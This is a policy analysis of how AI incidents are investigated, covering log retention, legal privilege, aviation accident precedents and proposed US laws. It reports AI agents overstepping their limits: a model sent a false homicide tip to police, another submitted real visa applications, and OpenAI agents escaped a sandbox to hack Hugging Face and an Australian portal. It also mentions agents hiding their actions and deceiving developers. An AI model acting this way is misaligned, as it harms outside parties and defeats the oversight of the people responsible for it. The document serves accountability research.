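Logs have to resist tampering because the agent may be able to reach them. In May 2026, six Western cybersecurity agencies warned in joint guidance of "deleted audit trails" when agents fail, according to the blog post *Six Governments Named the Attack. Nobody Specced the Defense*. METR's survey of 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions included attempts to hide what they had done, The Decoder reports. Anthropic found no such attempt in its four security-test incidents. The obvious precaution is to send each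 entry immediately to a separate system that the agent cannot edit or switch off.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which limits what a misbehaving agent can leave behind. But wiping those machines after each test would destroy evidence unless the developer had already copied it elsewhere.

The main weakness is that developers are free to ignore the whole document. American flight recorders were voluntary too in the early 1950s.

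### The false police tip

Two of Anthropic's own disclosures show how much an investigation can depend on how long records are kept. On July 18, 2026, one of its models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes that date to a local television station. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic noticed in late September, more than two months later. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and the police criticized the delay.

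Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead, Hoefer writes. It sent one incomplete application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the department had processed none of them. Anthropic informed officials in early October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal.

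Anthropic still had the transcripts. The table shows when they would have been gone if Anthropic deleted transcripts after a fixed period. It includes the security-test incident from January that Anthropic found in August.

| Event | When Anthropic found or reported it | 30 days | 90 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip, July 18 | Found in late September | Lost August 17 | Kept until October 16 | Kept until January 18, 2027 |
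| First visa form, May | Reported in early October | Lost by end of June | Lost by end of August | Kept until November |
| 19 visa forms, August | Reported in early October | Lost by end of September | Kept until at least October 30 | Kept until February 2027 |
| Security-test incident, January | Found in August | Lost by early March | Lost by early May | Lost by end of July |

Under a 30-day rule, the prompt that led to the police tip, the model's reasoning and its tool calls would have disappeared more than a month before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The police would still have had the submitted form, and Anthropic would probably still have had the model and its training records. But these cases came to light through a review of old transcripts. Without them, the tip might have stayed in the police files as an anonymous lead that came to nothing, and there would have been no investigation.

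A 90-day retention period would have preserved the transcript of the police tip, but only until nine days after the police heard about it. Outside investigators may not be ready that quickly. OpenAI and its outside researchers took eight days after the company announced its incident just to agree on terms. To keep the transcript longer, Anthropic would have had to suspend deletion, either voluntarily or under an order.

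A subtler danger is that incomplete records can mislead an investigator. In the case of the visa forms, a rule that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have erased the first application, from May, and kept the other 19. Without the May transcript, an investigator might have concluded that the behavior began in August and looked for something that had changed that summer.

Keeping logs for six months would have preserved those for all the forms and the tip, but not for the January incident. Keeping them for a year would have covered every case in the table. The US government's baseline for its own agencies' logs is six months in searchable form and a year in retrievable form, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The EU's AI Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen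 job applicants, but that rule generally doesn't cover a model under test inside a company.

Keeping every customer's conversations for a year would intrude heavily on privacy for the sake of investigating rare incidents. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records of ordinary use for a short default period, and keeping them longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Records of tests of unreleased models on machines that might reach the internet should also be kept longer. These transcripts contain little private information, and the developer's main cost would be storage.

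## Legal privilege: what investigators may see and what courts may use

A developer that has kept its transcripts can still refuse to hand over what its staff and consultants concluded from them. Four legal protections determine what an investigator may see and what a court may use. People often confuse them because each one prevents someone from seeing or using some evidence.

| Protection | Rule | Whom it protects | What victims can still use |
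|---|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege | A company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and material prepared for litigation | The company | Original records, and employees' testimony about the facts |
| Evidence bar | A court may not use an investigator's report, or part of it | Anyone the report criticizes | The published report as a guide to what they must prove |
| Witness and recording confidentiality | An investigator may not pass on statements or recordings, usually unless a court allows it | Witnesses and the people recorded | Their own questioning of the same witnesses, and records held elsewhere |
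| Safe harbour | A regulator reduces or waives the penalty for a prompt and candid report | Whoever reports | Usually the right to sue |

Legal privilege is the only one of the four protections that can keep evidence from the investigator. HSSIB, for example, can compel a hospital to produce almost anything except its privileged communications. Lawmakers created the other three to encourage people to tell investigators and regulators more.

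Privilege also gives an individual witness little protection, because it belongs to the company. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer about a mistake, the company can later waive its privilege and give the lawyer's notes to a prosecutor without her consent.

### The American rules for aviation

Under section 1154 of *Title 49*, the US evidence bar for aviation, no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over anything the report mentions. Congress had given railway accident reports similar protection in 1910. The wording covers only suits for damages, not criminal trials or suits that ask a judge to order a company to stop doing something.

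Under the NTSB's regulations, the bar covers the board's final report but not its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. Investigators can testify about what they saw in the wreckage but may not give opinions on the cause. A bereaved family's lawyers can therefore read the interviews and test results in the public docket, but they have to hire their own experts to explain what the evidence means.

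Cockpit recordings, which the board may not publish, have stronger protection. *49 USC 1114* requires it to publish only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. A plaintiff who wants more has to ask a judge, who examines the material in private. The judge can release more of the transcript only if the published part is not enough for a fair trial, and can release the recording only if the transcript is not enough either. Even then, the recording stays under seal and nobody may use it outside the case.

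### NASA's confidential reports

The best-known safe harbour in aviation began with a near miss. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending toward Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

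The FAA set up a scheme for reporting aviation safety incidents in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a report, and NASA's analysts remove the names before adding it to a public database. FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes.

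The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar data. It can then record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has had no other violation in the past five years. Some proposed AI laws would offer developers a similar promise.

NASA's scheme rarely disadvantages an injured person, because its protection excludes accidents. It is therefore a good model for AI near misses but offers little guidance on what to do once an AI system has hurt someone.

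### A balancing test for witnesses and recordings

Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 bars countries from releasing certain records for any purpose except the accident investigation. These include cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical information, air traffic control recordings, draft reports, and the investigators' analysis and opinions. An authority in each country can make an exception, but only if it decides that the benefit of releasing a record outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to that investigation or any future one. In England, that authority is the High Court.

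Most of these records are protected only while the investigator holds them. Cockpit recordings are protected no matter who holds them, and they must not be released to the public. Under Annex 13, countries should also direct requests for a record to its original source where possible, so an airline cannot make a maintenance log secret by giving the investigator a copy.

The English courts first had to decide who could apply the test. In March 2014 a helicopter crashed in Norfolk, killing four men. The coroner ordered the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) to give her the cockpit recording or a transcript. When it did not comply, she fined its chief inspector twice, according to the UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations*. In 2016 the High Court ruled that a coroner had no power to make such an order.

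The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Thomas, went further and said that a coroner should normally accept the AAIB's findings on the cause of a crash and should not reinvestigate it without credible evidence that the AAIB's work was "incomplete, flawed or deficient".

### Shoreham: the film but not the interview

On August 22, 2015, a vintage jet failed to complete a loop at an air show in Shoreham, on England's south coast, and crashed onto a main road. Eleven people died. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived, and the police asked the High Court for evidence the AAIB had gathered. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the court treated that evidence in three different ways.

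The judges refused to release what Hill had told the AAIB and found it "almost inconceivable" that such statements could ever go to the police. Releasing them would discourage future witnesses from being candid. It would also be unfair, because the AAIB can compel people to answer and does not routinely warn them, as the police must, that a court may hear what they say. The police could interview Hill themselves and had apparently done so.

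The police did get film from the cockpit cameras. No law had required Hill to fit them, and he seems to have wanted the footage for a broadcast, so the judges doubted that releasing it would stop other pilots from filming. The court refused to release reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition, for reasons it kept confidential. Prosecutors showed the film at Hill's manslaughter trial, and the jury acquitted him in March 2019.

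The coroner then asked for the film, the trial experts' reports and transcripts of the evidence so that she could assess a new theory that a lack of oxygen to the brain had impaired Hill. The theory came from a friend of Hill's who specialized in childhood cancer. The High Court refused her request in *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022). It applied Lord Thomas's rule and found no credible evidence of a flaw in the AAIB's work, so it saw no benefit in disclosure to weigh against the harm.

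That outcome was hard on the families, three of which had supported the coroner. A jury had already watched the film in open court, and Hill himself wanted the coroner to have it. The rule is also somewhat circular, since a coroner needs credible evidence of a flaw before she can see the material that might reveal one. The judges had good reason to trust the AAIB, which had spent 18 months on the case and had a century of experience. A new AI investigator would not have that record, so courts should probably be more willing to let others check its work.

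### How much does disclosure discourage witnesses?

In the 2022 case, an AAIB inspector, Julian Firth, testified that he knew of flight crews who had changed how they handled recordings because of earlier disclosures. After an inquest revealed their role, several experts had also told him that they would not help the AAIB again. The High Court accepted this evidence, although it came from the body that wanted to keep its records private. Courts elsewhere have been less convinced. In 2010 an Ontario appeals court let the parties to a damages suit have a cockpit recording, noting that nobody had presented evidence that disclosure would deter anyone.

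Britain and the United States protect almost opposite parts of an investigation. Britain's AAIB keeps its interviews secret, but English courts admit its reports in damages suits. Lord Justice Christopher Clarke noted evidence that most aviation claims settle on the basis of those reports. The American NTSB publishes its interviews, but courts there may not use its reports in such suits. Investigators in both countries still get enough cooperation to explain most crashes, so neither protection seems essential, at least for an investigator that can compel people to answer.

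### The Capital One ruling

Lawsuits have a greater effect on what companies write down about their own accidents. American law gives companies two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers to get legal advice, including the work of consultants the lawyers hire to help them. Work-product protection covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither makes the underlying facts secret, so emailing a server log to a lawyer does not protect the log.

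In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered a breach that had exposed the data of 106 million applicants, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to respond to such incidents and report on them. Capital One hired a law firm and four days later signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The work and the payment terms were the same, but Mandiant would now take its instructions from the lawyers and deliver its report to them. About 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant eventually received copies of the report.

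Capital One's customers sued and asked for the report. In June 2020, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). Work-product protection does not cover a document that a company would have produced in much the same form without a lawsuit, and Capital One could not show that its lawyers had made any real difference to the report.

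Capital One had warned that such a ruling would encourage companies to stop keeping a security firm on call, or to hire an unfamiliar one after each breach. The judge answered that companies could still protect an investigation by using different firms, contracts or teams. In January 2021, a court in Washington, D.C., ordered a law firm, Clark Hill, to disclose an analysis of its own breach. In response, Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* called on Congress to create a new privilege for such investigations.

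### When lawyers ask for no report

Many lawyers responded by asking for fewer written reports. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, security investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half usually told them not to. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most 25% did afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

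When lawyers did want a report, they helped write it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers also removed recommendations, because a client that adopted only three of nine recommendations could face awkward questions if one of the other six would have prevented a later breach.

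The worst security failures were the least likely to be written up. One lawyer said findings were sometimes "so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Companies with good security had less to fear from a report and were more likely to get one. The reports that exist therefore give too favorable a picture of how companies are attacked and how they respond.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are across the industry. Some interviewees also had a commercial interest in criticizing rival law firms. But the lawyers were describing their own practice, and had little reason to exaggerate a habit that makes their clients less secure.

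### AI companies and their lawyers

CrowdStrike similarly assisted OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face incident. If someone suing OpenAI asked for CrowdStrike's work, a judge who followed the Capital One ruling would consider whether OpenAI would have wanted much the same work without a lawsuit. It probably would have, since it needed to know how its agents had escaped. But the Capital One ruling, made in Virginia, does not bind other courts, and a careful lawyer could structure the next inquiry differently.

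On September 29, 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also claims that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own report is an obvious source for that claim because it disclosed the warnings of May and June. Other developers may respond by disclosing less.

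The group wants a court order to prevent further hacking, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An evidence bar copied from section 1154 might not apply to the group's request, because it is not a request for damages.

Fear of lawsuits also affects what companies share with one another. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years companies have not contributed their own cases as he had hoped. A company that documents a harm may be creating evidence for a plaintiff, and the risk is growing as courts apply product liability law to software. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

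McGregor advises companies to have their in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would let engineers fix a fault without creating a damaging document. But it resembles the practice that weakened breach investigations, and other companies would learn nothing from the incidents.

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that covers safety incidents. A company can withhold privileged documents from the commission. Its lawyers will usually advise it to do so, because most federal appeals courts treat handing them over voluntarily as giving up the privilege against private plaintiffs too.

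Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission also plans to open formal investigations of both companies. In EU competition cases, privilege does not cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2010. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, a memo by a developer's in-house lawyers in San Francisco could be privileged in California but available to officials in Brussels. Routing incidents through in-house lawyers would then protect the company much less than it expected.

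### Should the law protect candid reports?

The argument for protection is that companies consult their lawyers before deciding what to write down. As Hoefer points out, a report of exactly what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The present rules can therefore lead a company not to write one, which leaves the injured person, the investigator and the company's own engineers without the analysis. If the company wrote the report because it was protected, other developers could fix the same fault, and the plaintiff would be no worse off than before.

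Protection would leave the plaintiff worse off, however, if the company would have written the report anyway. Some companies do, as Capital One did, because they need it to repair their systems or satisfy a regulator. Protection would also help a company that had knowingly ignored a danger. It could tell the investigator everything, keep the admission out of court and pay less for the harm it caused.

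People harmed by AI would especially need an official analysis, because they may not know which model acted and the developer holds most of the records. Few plaintiffs could match the resources of the researchers who studied OpenAI's agents, and even those researchers could not read most of the transcripts themselves. An American-style bar on using the investigator's report in court would therefore harm them more than it harms the families of air crash victims, whose experts can work from the NTSB's docket.

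The evidence is strongest for protecting a company's own analysis after an incident. Schwarcz and colleagues found that fear of lawsuits had little effect on the security records companies made before a breach, even though privilege rarely covers those records. AI developers may behave differently, but that finding is a reason to let courts use their safety tests, risk assessments and monitoring alerts.

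Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege covering a company's response to a cyberattack. The company would keep the privilege even after sharing the protected material with insurers or regulators. In return, it would have to disclose a standard set of facts that plaintiffs could use. American laws already let companies share some information about attacks with the Department of Homeland Security without losing privilege, but they do little to make companies write a thorough analysis.

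### Protecting testimony and leaving the logs open

A compromise for AI would protect the investigator's opinions and what people tell the investigator, but leave facts and original logs open to courts. Suppose an AI agent empties a woman's bank account and she sues the developer. She could obtain the agent's transcript, the monitoring alerts and the messages that staff sent at the time. She could not obtain the engineers' interviews with the investigator, but her lawyer could question the engineers under oath. The Shoreham police, in a similar position, had the film but not the pilot's statement, and still had enough evidence for a prosecution.

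Experiments involve both fact and opinion. When an investigator reruns a model 100 times, the number of times it misbehaves is a fact, but the choice of what to test depends on the investigator's opinions. At Shoreham, the police dropped their request for the AAIB's speed calculations, and the judges agreed that the police could investigate such matters themselves. But a plaintiff cannot rerun a model that only the developer has, so she would need either the investigator's results or a court order allowing her own expert to run the tests on the developer's premises.

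Facts and opinions also appear in the same sentence. The lawyers who argued over the word "vulnerable" presumably saw it as an opinion, while the investigator thought he was reporting a fact. A judge could settle each dispute in private, but a long report might contain hundreds of them. A rule based on date and purpose would be simpler. Everything a company recorded before the inquiry would stay open, and only material created for the inquiry would be protected.

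The company should not be able to choose that date afterward. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, but the company did not link those agents to Hugging Face until July. If protection began with the first sign of trouble, two months of staff messages might become secret. Those messages would stay open if protection began only when the company notified the investigator, and the company would have a reason to report early, as pilots do under NASA's ten-day limit.

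Developers might also keep fewer logs if courts could use them. In the Shoreham case, pilots' representatives made the same argument about cameras fitted voluntarily. A legal duty to keep logs would remove most of this risk for AI. Cockpit recordings have special protection partly for the crew's privacy and dignity. A model's written reasoning does not need protection for that reason, though a court would still have to protect the privacy of any users whose conversations appear in it.

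No version of the compromise fully solves the problem of a witness who tells the investigator one thing and the court another. An engineer might admit in confidence that her manager told her to ignore an alert, then deny it under oath. The investigator would know that her testimony was false but could not say so. A judge could release the engineer's first statement under a test like Annex 13's, and a plaintiff who had lost their savings would have a strong claim to it. But the investigator could then offer future witnesses only the limited secrecy that HSSIB can offer a nurse.

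## Who investigates AI incidents now, and the bodies proposed

No government appears to have given an independent body the general job of investigating AI incidents. California and the EU require developers to report some incidents to officials, New York will do so from January 2027, and the White House demanded reports in October 2026. Members of Congress have proposed several bills since June 2026. Most would only add another reporting requirement, but two would create a board to review incidents.

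### What the law requires now

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Must anyone independent investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control; some deception of the developer by its model | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
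| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No |

The attack on Hugging Face came about six months after the Californian law took effect, but state officials said it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's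 systems, but they hurt nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

One part of the Californian definition requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but a lawyer could dispute this reading because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show the greater risk of catastrophe.

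Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but does not consider the work finished. The governor had vetoed his first bill and signed the second only after Wiener softened it to overcome industry opposition. Even reportable incidents might stay private, because developers report them to the state, not the public.

The EU's definition covers more incidents, and OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. Under the AI Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer analyses the cause itself and should include that analysis in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.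 It should keep the records for at least five years. The European Commission is a regulator, with powers to demand documents and impose fines. GovAI points out that developers don't have to share the lessons routinely with one another.

Short reporting deadlines also help only after somebody notices the incident. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. Johnson reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. A 72-hour rule could have shortened the delay between OpenAI learning of the breach and notifying the government, but not the delay before OpenAI learned of it.

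### The White House demand

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications its model had submitted. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force announced that all AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, calling this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

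The task force adopted its charter a week later and started work on a 120-day timetable. It warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). To encourage reporting, the task force also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would be a form of safe harbour, but it would not protect a company from private lawsuits.

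On December 3 the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors could help prevent incidents, but a company that hires its own auditor can usually influence the scope of the work, as OpenAI did with its invited researchers.

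### Bills that would create an investigator

In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He described three kinds of independent oversight: reviewing plans for important systems, monitoring the systems in use, and analyzing failures. The NTSB does only the last of these. A board that did all three would sometimes have to investigate a system it had already reviewed. The proposal attracted academic interest but never became law.

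The current proposal closest to the NTSB is a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create in September 2026. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. According to Johnson, the board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault or liability. It would also examine near misses, and it could criticize regulators because it would review gaps in federal oversight.

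Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face may not be either. The board could argue that it qualifies because the government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, but a developer could contest that in court, as Transocean contested the CSB's authority over its drilling rig. The board's remit would also exclude many harms that involve no hacking, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot.

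The other bill, a bipartisan one that DiMolfetta reported in November, would create a board to review both cyber and AI incidents. It followed a series of technology outages. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. The board would take up the work of the dormant CSRB.

After the Hugging Face attack, experts proposed a federal agency because, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) puts it, "luck is no substitute for the law". GovAI also recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would extend reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, when most of the known escapes happened. It also recommends pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports, and checks that developers carry out the fixes they promise.

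### Bills that would only require reports

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would close California's main gap by making loss of control of a frontier model reportable even if nobody was harmed. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. The Hugging Face incident would probably qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The bill's wording is especially important because it would also override state rules on incident reporting.

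The bill creates no accident investigator. The reports would go to a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. That official would have to review each report but would have no subpoena power to check whether it was complete. The official could raise the computing threshold at which the law covers a model but could not lower it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so some of those models could fall outside the law.

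The FRONTIER Act would also make the largest developers hire a licensed verification organization to assess their safety arrangements at least every six months. The developer would have to give the organization unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the organization would have to report any material limits on that access. These terms are better than those OpenAI offered its outside researchers. But the organization's job would not include working out what caused a particular incident, and the developer would choose and pay it. Steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the law of 1838, with poor results. The FRONTIER Act would at least add conflict-of-interest rules and let the government revoke a license.

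In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a different reporting bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department. It covers near misses in which luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm. The department could subpoena witnesses and records, but only to enforce the reporting rules. It could punish a developer for hiding an incident but would have no duty to find out why the incident happened.

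Moran's bill sets unusually strong limits on using reports as evidence. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, against the developer in any civil, criminal or administrative case. The bar on NTSB reports covers only suits for damages. Governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or punish it, except for breaking the reporting rules. They could, however, act on it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Submitting a report would not waive legal privilege. Plaintiffs could still prove their case with evidence they obtained independently, such as the original logs. This is close to the compromise of protecting testimony and leaving the logs open, but the bill does not require the developer to keep those logs.

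Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The board would develop tests and best practices rather than investigate incidents, and its members could include experts from AI companies. NIST would classify the incidents that companies and researchers chose to report, identify causal factors, and publish selected cases in a database, after consulting the developer about safety incidents.

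The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline, released on November 19 by three House members from both parties. It would require incident reports and safety frameworks, set civil penalties, create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and let states adopt stronger protections. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes outside checks on developers' work but mentions no accident investigator. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would impose a reporting duty and let the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

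The table compares the main proposals. A dash means there is no confirmed detail.

| Proposal | Creates an investigator? | Independence | Compulsory powers | Data duties | Evidence protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman's board, 2016 | Yes | Separate from developers | — | — | — | Never adopted |
| Markey's board | Yes | Five members confirmed by the Senate; coordinates with the commerce secretary | Subpoenas | — | No findings of legal fault | Introduced September 2026 |
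| Cyber and AI review board | Yes, a review board | — | — | — | — | Proposed November 2026 |
| Experts' federal agency | Yes | New agency | Could compel documents and testimony | — | — | Idea, September 2026 |
| GovAI's recommendations | Calls for independent investigations | Investigators independent of developers | Investigation compulsory in serious cases | Law specifies what developers keep | Pilot safe harbours | Policy brief, September 2026 |
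| FRONTIER Act | No | Reports go to a Commerce Department official | Fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Developers keep audit reports and redacted material | Confidential reports | In House committees |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Reports go to the Commerce Department | Subpoenas to enforce reporting; fines of up to $2 million a day | Initial report and updates | Broad evidence bar; privilege kept | Introduced June 2026 |
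| Warner's bill | No | Advisory board inside NIST | None over incidents | Voluntary reports | Confidential submissions; privilege kept | Introduced 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | None announced | — | Civil penalties; emergency power | Incident reports | — | Outline, November 2026 |

None of these bills is certain to pass. In September, Semafor judged that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which suggests that accident investigation was not its main purpose.

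### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The president could also dismiss the members of any new American board. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a ruling on independent agencies.

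The NTSB's statute contains the same limit, but it had already failed to protect one member. In May 2025, three months into the investigation of the Washington collision, Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Biden nominee. The White House gave no reason at the time. Brown sued, but the *Slaughter* ruling probably makes it much harder for him or any later member to win reinstatement.

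After Brown's dismissal, the board still blamed the FAA for the collision and rejected a third of the agency's replies to its recommendations. That is reassuring but weak evidence about the longer term, because a member who softens a finding to keep the job is unlikely to tell anyone.

An AI board might face more pressure than the NTSB does. The White House now receives incident reports and negotiates safety commitments with developers, so a serious investigation might have to examine whether the president's task force had ignored a warning. The fixed terms and the limit on members from one party in Markey's bill would make the board look more independent than it was, because the president could dismiss members who raised that question, or leave seats empty, as has happened at the CSB.

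Even if Congress cannot protect the board's members from dismissal, it can still protect their investigations. It could require the board to publish its factual evidence before the members vote, as the NTSB does, so that a weak conclusion would be easy to spot. It could also let career staff finish and publish investigations when the board has no members. Protection from dismissal is not essential, since Britain's accident investigation branches sit inside government departments and still criticize regulators. But they rely on ministers' restraint, which Congress cannot legislate.

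### Objections to a new body

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The CSB runs on $14 million a year and HSSIB on about £6 million. An AI investigator would need more computing than either, but OpenAI's three outside researchers estimated that the computing it gave them was worth about $400,000. Ten investigations on that scale would need about $4 million of computing, which the law could require the developer to provide.

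Hiring experts would be harder. Many of the best work for frontier developers, which can pay far more than a government agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a plan for the Commerce Department's AI center to test models before release, because the center would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. An investigator would have less work because it could choose a few cases a year. It could also use a developer's engineers under rules like the NTSB's party system, and bring in groups such as METR. It would still need enough experts of its own to tell when the developer's engineers were wrong, which the three outsiders at OpenAI could only partly do.

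Opponents could also say that too many bodies already investigate AI incidents. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic had to deal with the Federal Trade Commission, members of Congress, European officials and METR, and OpenAI also faced a lawsuit. Another inquiry would take more of their engineers' time. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry has objected to the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. But none of these inquiries combines compulsory powers with a no-blame purpose, and a new investigator could reduce the duplication if the others relied on its factual findings. AI evidence is also easier to share than the wreckage of a fertilizer store, because two agencies can each take an identical copy of a log.

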